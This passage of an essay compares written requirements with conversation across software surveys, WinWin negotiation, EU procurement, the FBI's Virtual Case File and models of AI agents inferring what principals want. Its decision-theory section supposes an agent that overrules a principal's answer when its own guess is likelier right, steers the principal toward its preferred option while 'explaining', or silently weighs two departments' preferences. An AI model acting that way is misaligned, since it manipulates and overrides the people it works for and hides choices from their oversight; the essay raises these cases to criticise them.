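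The survey's list of 21 problems has no entry for customers who disagree among themselves. "Inconsistent requirements" comes closest, but a dispute can also appear as a changing goal when the losing side reopens the question, or as an abstract requirement when both sides sign something vague. So the 19% figure is a poor measure of how often conflict causes trouble.

When Méndez Fernández and colleagues asked for causes, companies most often named lack of time (18%), lack of experience among the people handling requirements (18%) and weak qualifications (14%). Only 9% mentioned customers who did not know what they wanted. The reasons given for changing goals bear more directly on the two views of drafting. Of 61 reasons, about nine were changing business needs and eight were customers who did not know what they wanted. Only the reasons about uncertain customers support the construction view,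 and only weakly, because the people who build software can't tell whether a customer had no preference or had explained one badly.

There seems to be no 2025 or 2026 edition. *Req-Space*, a November 2026 paper on visual tools for reviewing requirements, still cites the 228 companies. It also cites a 2018 Project Management Institute survey in which respondents could name up to three main causes of project failure, and 35% named inaccurate requirements gathering. *Req-Space* points out that such surveys show what worries practitioners and do not measure whether reviewing requirements helps.

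### Turning a conflict into a requirement

Boehm, who led the comparison of prototyping and specifying, also developed a method for settling conflicts between the people with a stake in a system. He and his colleagues proposed the method, called WinWin, in 1994, and most later techniques for negotiating requirements are variations of it, according to *A Systematic Mapping of Software Requirements Negotiation Techniques*. *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference* lists the four kinds of entry that participants write:

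- A win condition is something a participant needs from the result.
- An issue is a conflict among win conditions.
- An option is a possible way to resolve an issue.
- An agreement records what the participants have accepted.

*Diverse Stakeholder Convergence* (Kukreja, 2018) breaks the method into eight steps, which a facilitator helps the group complete. At the clinic, the steps might go as follows.

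1. The group expands the list of topics. The manager's request mentioned only full slots, so somebody adds waiting and staffing.
2. Everyone enters win conditions where the others can see them. Finance wants at least 38 visits a day. Nursing wants no more than one overfull day in twenty.
3. The group merges duplicates and clears up ambiguous wording.
4. It writes a glossary. An "overfull day" becomes a day on which more patients arrive than there are slots.
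5. Participants rate each win condition by its value to the organization and by how easy it would be to achieve.
6. They discuss the issues and constraints that the ratings bring out. Finance and nursing both rate their own condition as valuable, but 48 bookings meet only the first and 45 meet only the second.
7. They record the issue and possible options.
8. They negotiate an agreement.

The recorded options could look like this if patients still miss 20% of appointments and the clinic is open 250 days a year. Nursing's limit then allows 12 of those days to be overfull.

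| Option | Average visits a day | Overfull days a year | Whose condition it meets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 bookings, 40 slots | 38.4 | 57 | Finance |
| 45 bookings, 40 slots | 36.0 | 10 | Nursing |
| 48 bookings, 43 slots | 38.4 | 6 | Both |

The last option requires staff time for three more slots, so the clinic has to decide who pays for it. If finance agrees to pay, the group can record both limits as requirements and the 43 slots as the current way to meet them. Recording them separately follows Ralph's advice and lets the clinic use text reminders later. If finance refuses, the issue stays open, but both departments know what they disagree about. The glossary also removes the useful vagueness that Eisenberg described.

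Neither department first asked for 43 slots. An agent could have found that option if it had known both limits, and it could have calculated the whole table in a moment, but it could not have committed finance to paying for the extra staff.

Real negotiations may contain fewer disputes than this example suggests. Boehm and Egyed (1998) analyzed records of negotiations in groups of projects that were developing multimedia archive systems for libraries. Most win conditions were uncontroversial, meaning that nobody had linked them to an issue. This favors the transmission view, because an agent could probably have written many of those entries from records or a short conversation. It also suggests that a principal who skips the negotiation may lose little on most points but a great deal on a few. Those few are hard to identify in advance, because a win condition looks controversial only after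 somebody has entered one that conflicts with it. The archive projects may also have had unusually few disputes, since a library's departments have less to disagree about than a clinic's nurses and accountants.

### Teams that talk instead of writing

Agile teams avoid long specifications by building in short cycles and discussing each version with the customer. Cao and Ramesh (2008), in *Agile Requirements Engineering Practices*, studied 16 American software organizations that worked this way. They argue that competition, technology and the preferences of the people involved can change so quickly that requirements become obsolete before a project ends, in which case fixing them in advance is inappropriate.

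These teams can correct a requirement after seeing what it produces, as participants in Shankar's study of language-model outputs did with their criteria. A customer who sees software every few weeks can also change direction without reopening a signed document.

Further analysis of the 16 organizations found two risks that agile practices could not deal with, a customer who was unable to do the job these methods require and a lack of agreement among customers. Frequent delivery lets one customer learn from each version, but if finance likes a version and nursing hates it, the team still doesn't know whose reaction to follow.

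The NaPiRE survey allows a rough comparison between agile companies and plan-driven ones, which use methods such as the waterfall model and specify more at the start. Among small companies, 60% of the agile ones and 64% of the plan-driven ones listed incomplete or hidden requirements as a critical problem. Among large companies, the shares were 44% and 47%. If writing more at the start reliably brought out hidden requirements, plan-driven companies should have listed this problem less often. However, the survey did not check how good their documents were, and a company with a careful process may notice omissions that others miss.

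Méndez Fernández and colleagues see support for agile methods in the answers about changing goals. This problem was among the top five for plan-driven companies of all three sizes, but not for small and medium-sized agile companies. Among large companies, however, changing goals troubled 44% of the 39 agile companies and 27% of the 30 plan-driven ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Eight of the large agile companies also blamed customers who did not know what they wanted, compared with one of the large plan-driven companies. The agile companies may have had more uncertain customers, or they may have talked to customers often enough to notice the uncertainty.

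Conversation also depends on the customer being available. Respondents from small agile companies complained that customers were too busy to explain what they needed, and one wrote, "Customer is busy and skips meetings." A principal who types one sentence to an agent and returns when the work is finished is also unavailable to explain what they need. Agents can deliver versions much faster than the teams in these studies could, but this helps only if the principal looks at them.

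### The document, the meetings and the organization

Companies that write good specifications probably also hold useful meetings and employ capable people. Any of these could explain why their projects go well, and most field studies do not measure them separately.

*Quantifying the Impact of Requirements Definition and Management Process Maturity* (Ellis and Berry, 2011) surveyed more than 400 organizations and found that those with more mature requirements practices had more successful projects. The respondents judged both the practices and the results, so people who were pleased with a project may have rated its practices highly too. Ellis also worked for a consulting firm that sells help with requirements maturity. The correlation is believable, but it can't show that a struggling company would improve by writing better documents.

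Ellis and Berry also describe a study by Hofmann and Lehner of 15 requirements teams, in which the most successful teams put twice as much effort into specifications as the least successful. The better teams may have written more because they had bigger budgets or abler people. In a cost model by Boehm that Ellis and Berry cite, very weak analysts multiply the cost of a project by 1.46 and very strong ones by 0.71. If everything else is equal, a project with very weak analysts therefore costs 2.06 times as much as one with very strong analysts (1.46 / 0.71).

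Studying one company over time removes some of the differences between organizations, but not all of them. Gellert (2021), in *Requirements Engineering and Management Effects on Downstream Developer Performance*, assessed a small Canadian software company in 2017 and again in 2019. Both its requirements practices and its developers' performance had improved, but Gellert could not tell which had caused the other. The company had also grown from about 70 employees to almost 100.

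The Unisys center provides a better test of whether individual skill explains the improvement, because most of its staff had worked there for 5 to 15 years. They thought their work improved after the process changed. But the center was also improving its quality assurance, planning and project tracking. Damian, Zowghi and Vaidyanathasamy, who studied the first stage of the change, also credited project leadership and senior management's support. Managers who can persuade isolated departments to work together may get better results with almost any method.

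The Unisys study also gives some clues about whether the meetings or the document mattered more. Its questionnaire listed eight parts of the new process, and engineers found three especially useful: the involvement of several teams, the group analysis sessions and the test scenarios. The first two happened mainly in meetings, but the test scenarios were written and resemble acceptance criteria.

Managers said discussions during the analysis sessions had sometimes left out the testing and documentation departments. Staff from those departments made up half of the respondents who did not agree that better communication had lasted into later stages. They could read the same requirements as everyone else, but reading them does not seem to have made up for being left out of the discussions. Only 24 people answered this question, and testers may have had other reasons to be dissatisfied.

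The document became more useful later. Of the 23 people who answered a question about it, 86% agreed that the requirements helped them remember how a feature was meant to work, and 90% agreed that they helped with checking that nothing was missing. The document thus served as a record and as a standard to check work against, while the meetings did more to reveal omissions and disagreements.

*Process Implications of Social Networking-Based Requirements Negotiation Tools* reports that teams using a wiki version of WinWin negotiated aloud and only afterwards updated the pages to record what they had agreed. Each team had 30 to 50 pages to maintain, which was a heavy burden. An agent could now do nearly all of that upkeep, as long as the team still did the negotiating.

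## Public purchasing: requests for proposals and acceptance terms

Unlike companies, public bodies often can't choose how much to write down before they commission work. For larger contracts, they usually have to publish what they want before suppliers compete to provide it.

The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets out rules for public purchasing in EU countries. From January 2024 it applied to most purchases of goods and services worth at least €143,000 by central government or €221,000 by regional and local bodies, and to building works worth at least €5,538,000. What the directive calls a "procurement document" serves much the same purpose as a request for proposals. The term covers anything the buyer produces to describe the purchase, including the public notice, the technical specifications and the proposed contract terms.

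### From a need to an acceptance test

Suppose the clinic is a public body that wants to hire a company to run its bookings for about €350,000. The purchase might go through these steps.

| Step | Who has to agree | What becomes binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of need | Finance, nursing and whoever controls the budget | Nothing outside the clinic |
| Request for proposals | The departments and the purchasing office | The needs and rules on which every bidder relies |
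| Evaluation criteria, published with the request | The departments, before any bid arrives | The standard for comparing bids |
| Contract | The clinic and the winning supplier | The work, the price and the terms |
| Acceptance test, written into the contract | The clinic and the supplier | Whether the clinic has to accept the work and pay |

The clinic's finance and nursing staff can easily change their minds only before the request for proposals is published. After that, some suppliers spend money preparing bids and others decide not to compete, based on what it says. The acceptance test also binds the clinic, so if the system passes, the clinic owes the supplier its fee even if the nurses dislike the system.

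To write the evaluation criteria, the departments have to settle the question they could avoid when they only combined their lists of objectives. Suppose bid A costs €300,000 and allows 57 overfull days in a 250-day year, while bid B costs €360,000 and allows 10. The clinic gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and more expensive bids proportionally fewer, so B gets 83.3. For crowding, each bid's score is the percentage of days that are not overfull, which is 77.2 for A and 96 for B.

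| Weights | Bid A | Bid B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% price, 40% crowding | 90.9 | 88.4 |
| 50% price, 50% crowding | 88.6 | 89.7 |

Bid A wins if price counts for more than 53% of the total. The scoring formula matters as much as the weights. If the clinic instead gave 100 points to the bid with the fewest overfull days and scored the other in proportion, A would get 17.5 points for crowding and would win only if price counted for more than 83%.

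Finance and nursing should choose the weights and the formula before they see the bids. In Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, committing to hiring criteria in advance removed discrimination, and the same reasoning applies to scoring bids.

### How much detail is worth paying for

Even a long contract is what economists call incomplete, meaning that something can happen that its terms don't cover, so the two sides have to renegotiate. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) draws on facts from the private construction industry to model the buyer's trade-off, in which a more comprehensive design costs more at the start but saves some renegotiation later.

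A simplified version with invented figures shows how the trade-off works. Let C be the cost of a design that covers every situation, τ the chance that the actual design covers whatever happens, and K the cost of renegotiating if it doesn't. The last few situations are the hardest to foresee, so suppose that a design costs Cτ². The buyer's expected cost is then

Cτ² + (1 − τ)K

which is lowest when τ = K / 2C, provided that K is less than 2C. A complex project has a higher C, so the best design for it covers less.

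The type of contract matters too. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier keeps whatever it saves and so has a reason to economize, but any change means negotiating a new price. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee, which makes changes easy but gives the supplier little reason to keep costs down. Suppose renegotiation costs €60,000 under a fixed-price contract and €10,000 under a cost-plus contract, and the cost-plus supplier wastes €30,000.

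| | Simple purchase | Complex purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a complete design (C) | €37,500 | €100,000 |
| Best coverage under a fixed price | 80% | 30% |
| Expected cost under a fixed price | €36,000 | €51,000 |
| Expected cost under cost-plus, including waste | €39,300 | €39,800 |

The fixed price is cheaper for the simple purchase and cost-plus is cheaper for the complex one, the pattern Bajari and Tadelis derived. A buyer can also specify too much. If the clinic insisted on 80% coverage for the complex purchase at a fixed price, it would spend €64,000 on the design and expect €12,000 in renegotiation costs, a total of €76,000. With no design, it would expect to lose €60,000.

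Renegotiation is expensive for buyers. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated that adapting highway paving contracts cost between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid, or $75,000 to $140,000 on a $1 million contract. Bidders factored these costs into their prices, so the buyer's price partly reflected gaps in the contract before paving began. Paving is fairly standard work, and the share could well be higher for custom software.

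Agents make drafting cheaper, so by this reasoning the clinic should write more. If an agent halved the cost of a complete design for the complex purchase, the best coverage under a fixed price would double to 60%. But the calculation assumes that the clinic already knows what it would want in every situation and pays only to foresee and describe those situations. If finance and nursing have to argue about each one, most of the cost comes from reaching agreement, which an agent can't do for them.

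### Private buyers who negotiate

A private buyer can also pick a contractor first and work out the design with them. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examined private building contracts awarded in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Buyers negotiated almost half of the non-residential projects instead of auctioning them, and they were more likely to negotiate the complex ones.

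In an auction, the buyer needs a finished design so that everyone bids on the same thing. Bajari and colleagues suggest that auctions may therefore work badly when a project is complex, the design is incomplete or few bidders are available. Auctions may also discourage buyers from talking with contractors, whose expertise could help with the design.

The contracts show what buyers chose, but not whether negotiated buildings turned out better. Most of these buyers, though, were spending their own money and had reason to choose carefully. Their choices suggest that for a complicated job it can be worth paying a knowledgeable person to question the request before it becomes final. An AI agent with broad knowledge of construction could do some of this questioning. A contractor has the advantage of bearing the consequences of the answers, but also has an interest in selling a bigger building.

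Public buyers can't copy this approach freely, because an official who picks a contractor and then negotiates in private could be doing it to help a friend.

### Competitive dialogue

EU law offers public buyers a compromise called competitive dialogue, in which they talk to several selected bidders before asking for final offers. According to Burnett's *Competitive Dialogue*, the European Commission first conceived it for infrastructure and complex services, and the 2014 directive made it easier to justify. A buyer may use it if, for instance, existing products would need adapting or the purchase involves design or innovation. Buyers shouldn't use it for off-the-shelf products that many suppliers can provide.

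Article 30, which appears in the directive's *Rules on Public Contracts*, prescribes the following order:

1. The buyer publishes its needs, requirements and award criteria, with an indicative timetable.
2. Suppliers have at least 30 days to ask to take part, and the buyer invites some of them.
3. The buyer discusses possible solutions with the participants. It may drop solutions along the way by applying the published criteria.
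4. Once it has found one or more solutions that could meet its needs, it closes the dialogue and asks for final tenders.
5. It judges the tenders by the criteria it published at the start and chooses the best ratio of quality to price.

By allowing this procedure, the European Union accepts that buyers can't always specify a purchase alone, but it still requires them to define their needs beforehand. The dialogue is meant to find the best means of satisfying those needs, and the preamble likewise refers to buyers who are "unable to define the means of satisfying their needs". The law therefore treats needs much as the transmission view does, as something the buyer brings to the dialogue. Buyers must also describe their needs in a related procedure, in which they negotiate with bidders over the tenders themselves.

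This division works well for many purchases. The clinic could publish a limit on overfull days and learn from bidders that text reminders or three extra slots could meet it.

Suppose one bidder demonstrates which patients would wait longest, and the clinic realizes that it cares about equal waits. It may discuss this with bidders, since the dialogue can cover every aspect of the purchase. But it still has to judge the final tenders by the original criteria, and at that stage it may not change its stated needs in a way likely to distort competition or discriminate. A company that specializes in fair scheduling might have competed if the notice had mentioned equal waits. The clinic may have to either restart the purchase or buy something it no longer fully wants.

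The clinic also needs a bidder's specific consent before it reveals that bidder's idea, such as a clever reminder system, to the others. These rules are reasonable protection for bidders, but they make it harder for a buyer to deal with needs it discovers late. Finance and nursing would do better to have their argument before the notice goes out. The directive also allows preliminary market consultations, where a buyer can hear from suppliers before it commits itself.

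### The FBI's Virtual Case File

The FBI's attempt to replace its case files shows what can happen when a public buyer is still working out what it needs after signing a contract. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005) gives the official account. In June 2001 the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to modernize its main investigative software. Agents using the existing system had to go through 12 screens to upload one document.

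The original plan was to put a web interface on the old system. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI decided that this would not support its new focus on preventing terrorism. Between January and June 2002, FBI staff and contractors held joint design sessions. They dropped a plan to replace five separate applications and asked for an entirely new system, the Virtual Case File, which would replace paper files throughout the bureau.

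SAIC delivered a version in December 2003. The FBI rejected it, at first listing 17 problems and later nearly 400. The FBI also refused SAIC's offer to finish the job for another $56 million and another year. It ended the project in March 2005, after three years and $170 million, according to the Inspector General's *Pre-Acquisition Planning for and Controls over the Sentinel Case Management System* (2006). In testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-76*, FBI director Robert Mueller put the loss at $104.5 million after subtracting unspent money and the services and equipment the bureau could still use.

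People often cite the project as a lesson in writing requirements first, and the Inspector General named the lack of specific requirements as a major cause. Mueller agreed that the requirements were incomplete when the FBI signed the contract. But a complete specification in June 2001 would have described a system that the bureau no longer wanted three months later. The Inspector General argued more convincingly that a written baseline would have made the changes easier to manage, because no one can estimate the cost of a change without knowing what it alters.

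Missing requirements also don't fully explain the failure in December 2003. Mueller testified that the requirements had been solid since November 2002, more than a year before the delivery. SAIC told the Senate instead that agents would look at a piece of software, reject it and ask for changes in a "we-will-know-it-when-we-see-it" approach, and that the FBI changed its mind late in 2003 about how to manage records. SAIC had an obvious interest in blaming its customer. But the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that reviewed the software for the FBI, could find no assurance that the requirements were complete and correct, which casts doubt on Mueller's date.

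The agents behaved much like the participants in Shankar's study, who revised their criteria as they looked at a model's outputs. Brooks would have encouraged this, but it did so much damage here because SAIC had eight teams building parts of the system at once, and the FBI planned to switch the whole bureau over in one step. Each change affected related parts of the design, which made this an expensive way for the FBI to learn what it wanted.

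Weak management made this worse. The FBI had signed a cost-plus contract with no firm milestones and no penalties for missing them. Zalmai Azmi, its chief information officer, testified that the bureau could have moved to a stricter contract after the design sessions in 2002, but did not. From November 2001 onward, fifteen people held key technology management posts on the wider modernization project, including five permanent or acting chief information officers.

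There was a case for the cost-plus contract, since Bajari and Tadelis argue that cost-plus makes most sense for complex projects with many unknowns. But the buyer has to watch the supplier closely, and the FBI lacked the engineers to do so. Outside engineers found 37 basic flaws in the design. One server sat directly above its backup, so a spilled can of soda could have disabled both. Better statements of what FBI agents wanted wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

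The most convincing explanation is therefore that the requirements kept changing and nobody at the FBI could price a change or refuse it. Later events fit this explanation. In 2004 the FBI and SAIC agreed for the first time on fixed requirements and acceptance criteria for a reduced version, and SAIC delivered it on time and within budget that December. The bureau also froze the requirements for a separate system for intelligence reports, which it built in six months for $350,000. But the reduced version was only about a tenth of the original, and the reporting system adapted existing software, so both might have succeeded even without fixed requirements.

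Without acceptance criteria, the FBI and SAIC also could not settle who was at fault. The FBI said the December 2003 version did not meet its requirements. SAIC replied that some of the 17 problems were new requirements. If they had agreed on a test before delivery, they could have checked who was right.

### What only a public buyer loses

A private buyer loses little by skipping written requirements if the agent guesses correctly and nobody disagrees. A public buyer still loses something, because bidders and taxpayers also rely on the requirements and can't inspect what an agent inferred the buyer wanted.

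The most immediate loss is equal treatment. Bidders can compete fairly only if they all know what the buyer is asking for. The European Union allows buyers to speak with bidders but asks them to keep a sufficient record of any conversation that could affect the bids, so that someone can check whether the buyer treated everyone alike. An agent answering bidders' questions would produce such a record automatically. It might also answer the same question differently for two bidders and give one an unintended advantage. The clinic could avoid this by sending every answer to all bidders.

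Losing bidders would also find it harder to challenge the decision. If the clinic publishes weights of 60% for price and 40% for crowding, the company behind bid B can recalculate the scores and see that it lost by 2.5 points. If an agent picks the supplier it thinks the clinic would prefer, the company can disagree with the choice, but it has no published standard to show that the clinic broke its own rules, and an explanation the agent writes afterward wouldn't provide one.

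If AI agents made purchases without written requirements, the public would lose a record of what officials asked for and what they later changed. The Inspector General could trace delays in the FBI's project through its quarterly reports to Congress. EU confidentiality rules let buyers disclose the non-confidential parts of their contracts, including later changes. An agent's log wouldn't show which official had agreed to a change.

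A public body can still have an agent draft the request or help to score the bids. The directive requires buyers to communicate electronically for most of the process, but it doesn't require them to evaluate bids automatically. Once the clinic issues a draft, the document counts as the clinic's, whoever or whatever wrote it. In a competitive dialogue, the buyer must define the needs, treat bidders equally and assess the tenders. The sensible division is for the agent to suggest wording, look for gaps and do the arithmetic, while named officials, who will have to defend the award, choose the needs and the weights and sign it.

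The officials should also find out who supplies the agent. FBI inspectors found that someone advising the bureau on funding for its modernization contracts worked for a company providing services on the same project. An agent supplied by a company that hopes to bid creates a similar conflict of interest. Criteria that slightly favor that company's product would be hard to spot in a well-written draft.

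These safeguards matter less for small purchases. If the clinic asks an agent to buy €2,000 worth of text-message reminders, the purchase falls far below the EU thresholds. National rules may still apply, but few suppliers would bid or contest the result. The clinic can also cancel the service next month if patients ignore the messages.

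## Agents that infer what the principal wants

A private principal can usually commission work without publishing anything. An agent that could infer what the principal wants from records and habits would save them from writing requirements and answering questions. Computer scientists have modeled this idea mathematically. Their models give a clear rule for when an agent should ask, but the assumptions leave out most of what a written requirement does.

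### A reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model assistance as a game between a person and a robot. Both players earn the same reward, but it depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. In each round, both see the state of the world *s*. The person takes an action *a*, the robot takes an action *b*, and each earns R(s, a, b; θ). Together they try to maximize the expected total

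Σ γ^t × R(s, a, b; θ), summed over the rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At the start the robot knows only how likely each value of θ is. It learns more by watching the person, and θ itself never changes.

At the clinic, θ could be the number of visits the manager would give up to avoid one overfull day. The reward for a year is then

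visits − θ × overfull days

Going from 45 bookings a day to 48 adds 600 visits and 47 overfull days a year, so 48 is the better choice if θ is below 600 / 47, or about 12.8. To choose without written instructions from the manager, the agent only needs enough evidence to tell whether the manager's θ is above or below 12.8.

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates people's goals from their behavior, on the assumption that they act about as efficiently as they can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that efficient behavior can be a poor way to teach. In their example, a robot watches a person make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ.

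Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each item is worth 1. If the person makes two staples, a robot that expects efficient behavior concludes only that θ is between 0 and 0.5, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the items they make themselves but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

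In simulations with 500 randomly chosen goals, robots also did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after efficient ones, though no real people took part. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally, but its method still depends on the person knowing θ.

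This is a mathematical version of the transmission view, in which the principal knows what they want before the game begins and the agent's only problem is that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow that people misstate their objectives, citing King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. But the example fits the construction view about as well, since Midas may have wanted exactly that and changed his mind only when he found he couldn't eat.

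### When a question is worth its cost

A small example shows when an agent should ask. An agent has to choose between two options. The result is worth 10 if its choice matches what the principal wants and 0 if not. Asking subtracts 1 from the result's value, because it takes up the principal's time. The agent's best guess is right with probability *p*.

Value of acting on the guess = 10p

Value of asking first = 10 − 1 = 9

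Asking is worthwhile only when *p*, the probability that the agent guesses right, is below 0.9. An agent that guesses right 70% of the time gains 2 by asking, while one that guesses right 95% of the time loses 0.5. An agent that infers accurately enough therefore has no reason to ask, even if its question is a good one.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If a match is worth V and asking reduces that value by c, the agent should ask whenever *p*, its probability of guessing correctly, is below 1 − c/V. If c is 1 and V is 1,000, it should ask unless it is at least 99.9% sure. So as agents get better at guessing, they should stop asking trivial questions first. An agent setting a clinic's booking policy for a year would need to be extremely confident before it skipped the question.

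### A principal who has not decided

So far the principal has always known the answer. Suppose instead that with probability 0.4 they have no formed view and, if asked, pick one of the two options at random. In those cases, a choice counts as a match if it is the option they would want once they understood both. The agent's guess is right with probability 0.7, whether or not the principal has a formed view.

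A bare question now gets a useful answer 60% of the time and a coin toss 40% of the time:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 7

Acting on the guess is also worth 7, so asking adds nothing. The agent could instead explain what each option would lead to and then ask. If explaining lowers the value by 2 and lets the principal form a view, this approach is worth 10 − 2 = 8.

| Chance that the principal has no formed view | Act on the guess | Ask a bare question | Explain, then ask |
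| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 20% | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 40% | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 60% | 7 | 6 | 8 |

An agent could ask the clinic's manager only "45 or 48 bookings?", or it could also explain that 48 brings in 600 more visits a year and 47 more overfull days. A manager who has never thought about crowding can answer the bare question instantly, and the agent can't tell from the answer that it was a guess.

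In this example, a very good guesser would score better by ignoring any answer that contradicts its guess. If *p* rises to 0.85, the guess is more reliable than the answer, which is right only 80% of the time because 40% of principals answer at random. Most principals would object to being overruled even if the agent were right, but the payoffs include no penalty for it.

The explanation has a problem too. An agent could describe the options evenly, or it could talk the principal into the option it was going to choose anyway. Both end in a match, so both are worth 8. This can't happen in the game with the robot, because nothing the robot does can change θ. Real principals are easier to influence. Ariely and colleagues found that an arbitrary number changed how much people wanted to be paid for listening to a noise.

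### What the payoffs leave out

Discovery has no value in the original game, because the person knows θ from the first round. The example above counts only how forming a view helps with the choice at hand, but if the manager learns that crowded days matter to them, that will also affect staffing, the budget and the next dozen requests. If the same view settles five decisions, acting on a 70% guess each time is worth 35 in total and acting on a 95% guess is worth 47.5, while one explanation at the start is worth 50 − 2 = 48. Counting what the principal learns can therefore justify an explanation that a single decision would not.

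The payoffs also arrive automatically, without anyone having to decide whether the result matched what the principal wanted. A real principal has to judge the result after seeing it, when it is easy to change the standard. The agent's own estimate of θ can't serve as the standard either, because the agent would be checking its work against the guess that produced it.

The game also doesn't reward anyone for keeping a record. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, without knowing how the robot formed that belief. That makes sense for two players who stay until the end, but the clinic's next manager would want to know why the agent treats an overfull day as worth 11 visits and whether anyone agreed to that.

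Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant the theory as a definition of the problem of giving machines the right goals, so these omissions are not mistakes. Anyone could add terms for learning, checking and record-keeping. But an agent designed around the payoffs as they stand would treat a specification as something that only reduces the payoff.

### Two departments and no single parameter

Disagreement is harder to model. Suppose finance would give up 5 visits to avoid an overfull day and nursing would give up 25. The best number of bookings is 48 by finance's figure and 45 by nursing's. The clinic has no θ of its own, so the agent can't discover one however much data it collects.

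In the two-player game, a robot that can learn nothing more should act on its average estimate of θ. This makes sense when the robot is unsure about one person's fixed preference. If the clinic's agent averages across two departments in the same way, it gets 15 and chooses 45 bookings. But if finance writes twice as many emails about bookings and the agent gives each email equal weight, the average is (5 + 5 + 25) / 3 = 11.7, and the agent chooses 48. The choice shifts toward the department that leaves more records, and neither department knows that the agent weighed their preferences against each other.

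If they find out, both have a reason to exaggerate. In the paperclip example, the person acted a little unnaturally so that the robot would learn, and both players gained. Rival principals would use the same kind of teaching to lobby the agent. People exaggerate in meetings too, but there the other side is present and can object.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave groups with competing objectives to future work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) addresses such groups more directly, drawing on a long-standing argument in economics that individual preferences alone don't add up to a coherent goal for a group. Somebody has to make a collective judgment about which values to pursue, and some members will disagree with it. An agent can predict or propose such a judgment, but if it makes the judgment without telling anyone, it is governing the clinic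 in a small way.

### Gaps that shared norms can fill

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's instructions with a contract, which can't cover everything that might happen. One reason they give is that people avoid the mental effort of "discovering, evaluating and drafting" terms. Discovering and evaluating come before drafting, so making drafting easier removes only part of the effort.

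People also leave gaps in agreements on purpose, sometimes because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. A manager can reasonably give an agent a rough instruction for the same reason, intending to improve it later. This works only if somebody revisits the instruction, and if the agent fills the gap smoothly, nobody may see a reason to do so.

The most useful part of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument concerns gaps in instructions that people rarely need to discuss. If a robot earns rewards for moving boxes across a room and its reward doesn't account for vases, it will knock over a vase in its path. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases will walk around it, knowing from law, custom and the prospect of a bad reputation that the contract has an implied term about breaking things. They therefore want an AI system to consult such norms when its instructions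 don't cover a situation.

They wrote this in 2018, before language models were trained on so much human writing. A current agent would probably not break the vase. It also knows without a written rule not to book a routine appointment for three in the morning or tell one patient about another's illness. Spelling out all such things in a specification would be wasteful, so the case for inference is strong here.

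But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe cases where the right answer changes. The boxes may hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred to the people who need the equipment. An implied term works when practically everyone involved would fill the gap the same way. No custom fixes how many visits an overfull day is worth, so even perfect knowledge of norms would not settle whether the clinic's agent should choose 45 or 48.

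Economic research on measurement suggests another way inference could go wrong. When a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test scores, for instance, encourages them to teach to the test. An agent's inferences could be similarly biased toward what is recorded. A clinic's computer counts every visit, but a nurse's frustration appears in the records only if the nurse complains. An agent learning from those records would know much more about what the finance department wants than about what the nurses want.

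### Research agents that fill gaps themselves

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when deep research agents carry on with a request that leaves something out. These agents search for sources over many steps and write long reports with citations.

To learn what people leave out of their questions, they collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. They picked out 203 cases in which a researcher rewrote a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Among these 176 cases, the first question lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or place, in 45%, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare, in 33%.

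Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests. "NSAIDs", for example, became "pain relievers". Three agents answered both the complete and the vaguer questions, and another model scored all the answers against the complete question. The loss from vagueness is therefore

average of (score of the answer to the vague question − score of the answer to the complete question)

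Removing even one key detail, such as the scope or a technical term, significantly lowered the agents' scores. The agents often failed to notice that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they often went ahead without asking. Their searches drew less on the user's question and more on what the models had learned in training. They also searched more widely but did not use more of what they found.

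The citations, however, stayed about as accurate as before. For the agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share of citations that supported their claims fell by about two percentage points, and for a smaller open model it rose by less than half a point. Neither change was statistically significant. A principal who checks an agent's work by following up its sources will therefore not find out that the report answers a somewhat different question.

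These results have limits. GPT-5.4 is now several versions old. The tools that Wen and colleagues list let the agents search, read and calculate but not question the user, which may have encouraged them to carry on. The scoring also treats the complete question as what the user wanted, so the test measures how well an agent recovers a known want and can't show what happens when the user has none.

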